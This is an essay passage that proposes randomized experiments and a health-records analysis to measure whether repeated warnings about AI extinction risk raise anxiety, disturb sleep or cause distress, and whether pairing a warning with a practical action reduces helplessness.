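Researchers could test the effect of repeated warnings without frightening anyone further. They could recruit several thousand people who already see a lot of news about AI and randomly assign half to use a filter that hides posts about extinction for eight weeks. The others would hide posts about an unrelated topic, such as golf, so that both groups changed their routine. Allcott and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment in which they paid people to give up Facebook for four weeks, and found that their well-being improved slightly.

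Each week, participants would report their p(doom), their anxiety on a standard clinical questionnaire, how they had slept and whether they had missed work. The researchers would contact them again after six months. The researchers would also record who had an anxiety disorder or OCD at the start, because a large effect on people like Hana could be missed in an average. Anyone who reported thoughts of suicide would need prompt help, whichever group they were in.

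A second experiment could test how people who know little about AI risk respond to a first warning. One group would read an accurate warning, and another would read a neutral article about AI, which *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used as a baseline in a study of experts. Comparing these two groups would show whether the warning has an effect beyond that of reading about AI. A third group would read the warning along with something practical they could do, such as writing to a representative. If that group felt less helpless a month later, campaigners could change their messages without hiding the danger.

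Neither experiment would be large enough to detect very rare harms. To detect those, researchers could use national health records, in countries that keep them, to see whether emergency psychiatric visits or new prescriptions for anxiety rose after Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026. Doctors would also have to record what patients were afraid of, since layoffs or an election might have caused a rise that month.

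The filter experiment would be the most useful for Daniel. If people who stopped seeing the warnings slept better while their p(doom) stayed the same, he would have good reason to read less about AI, whether or not his estimate of one in ten is correct.
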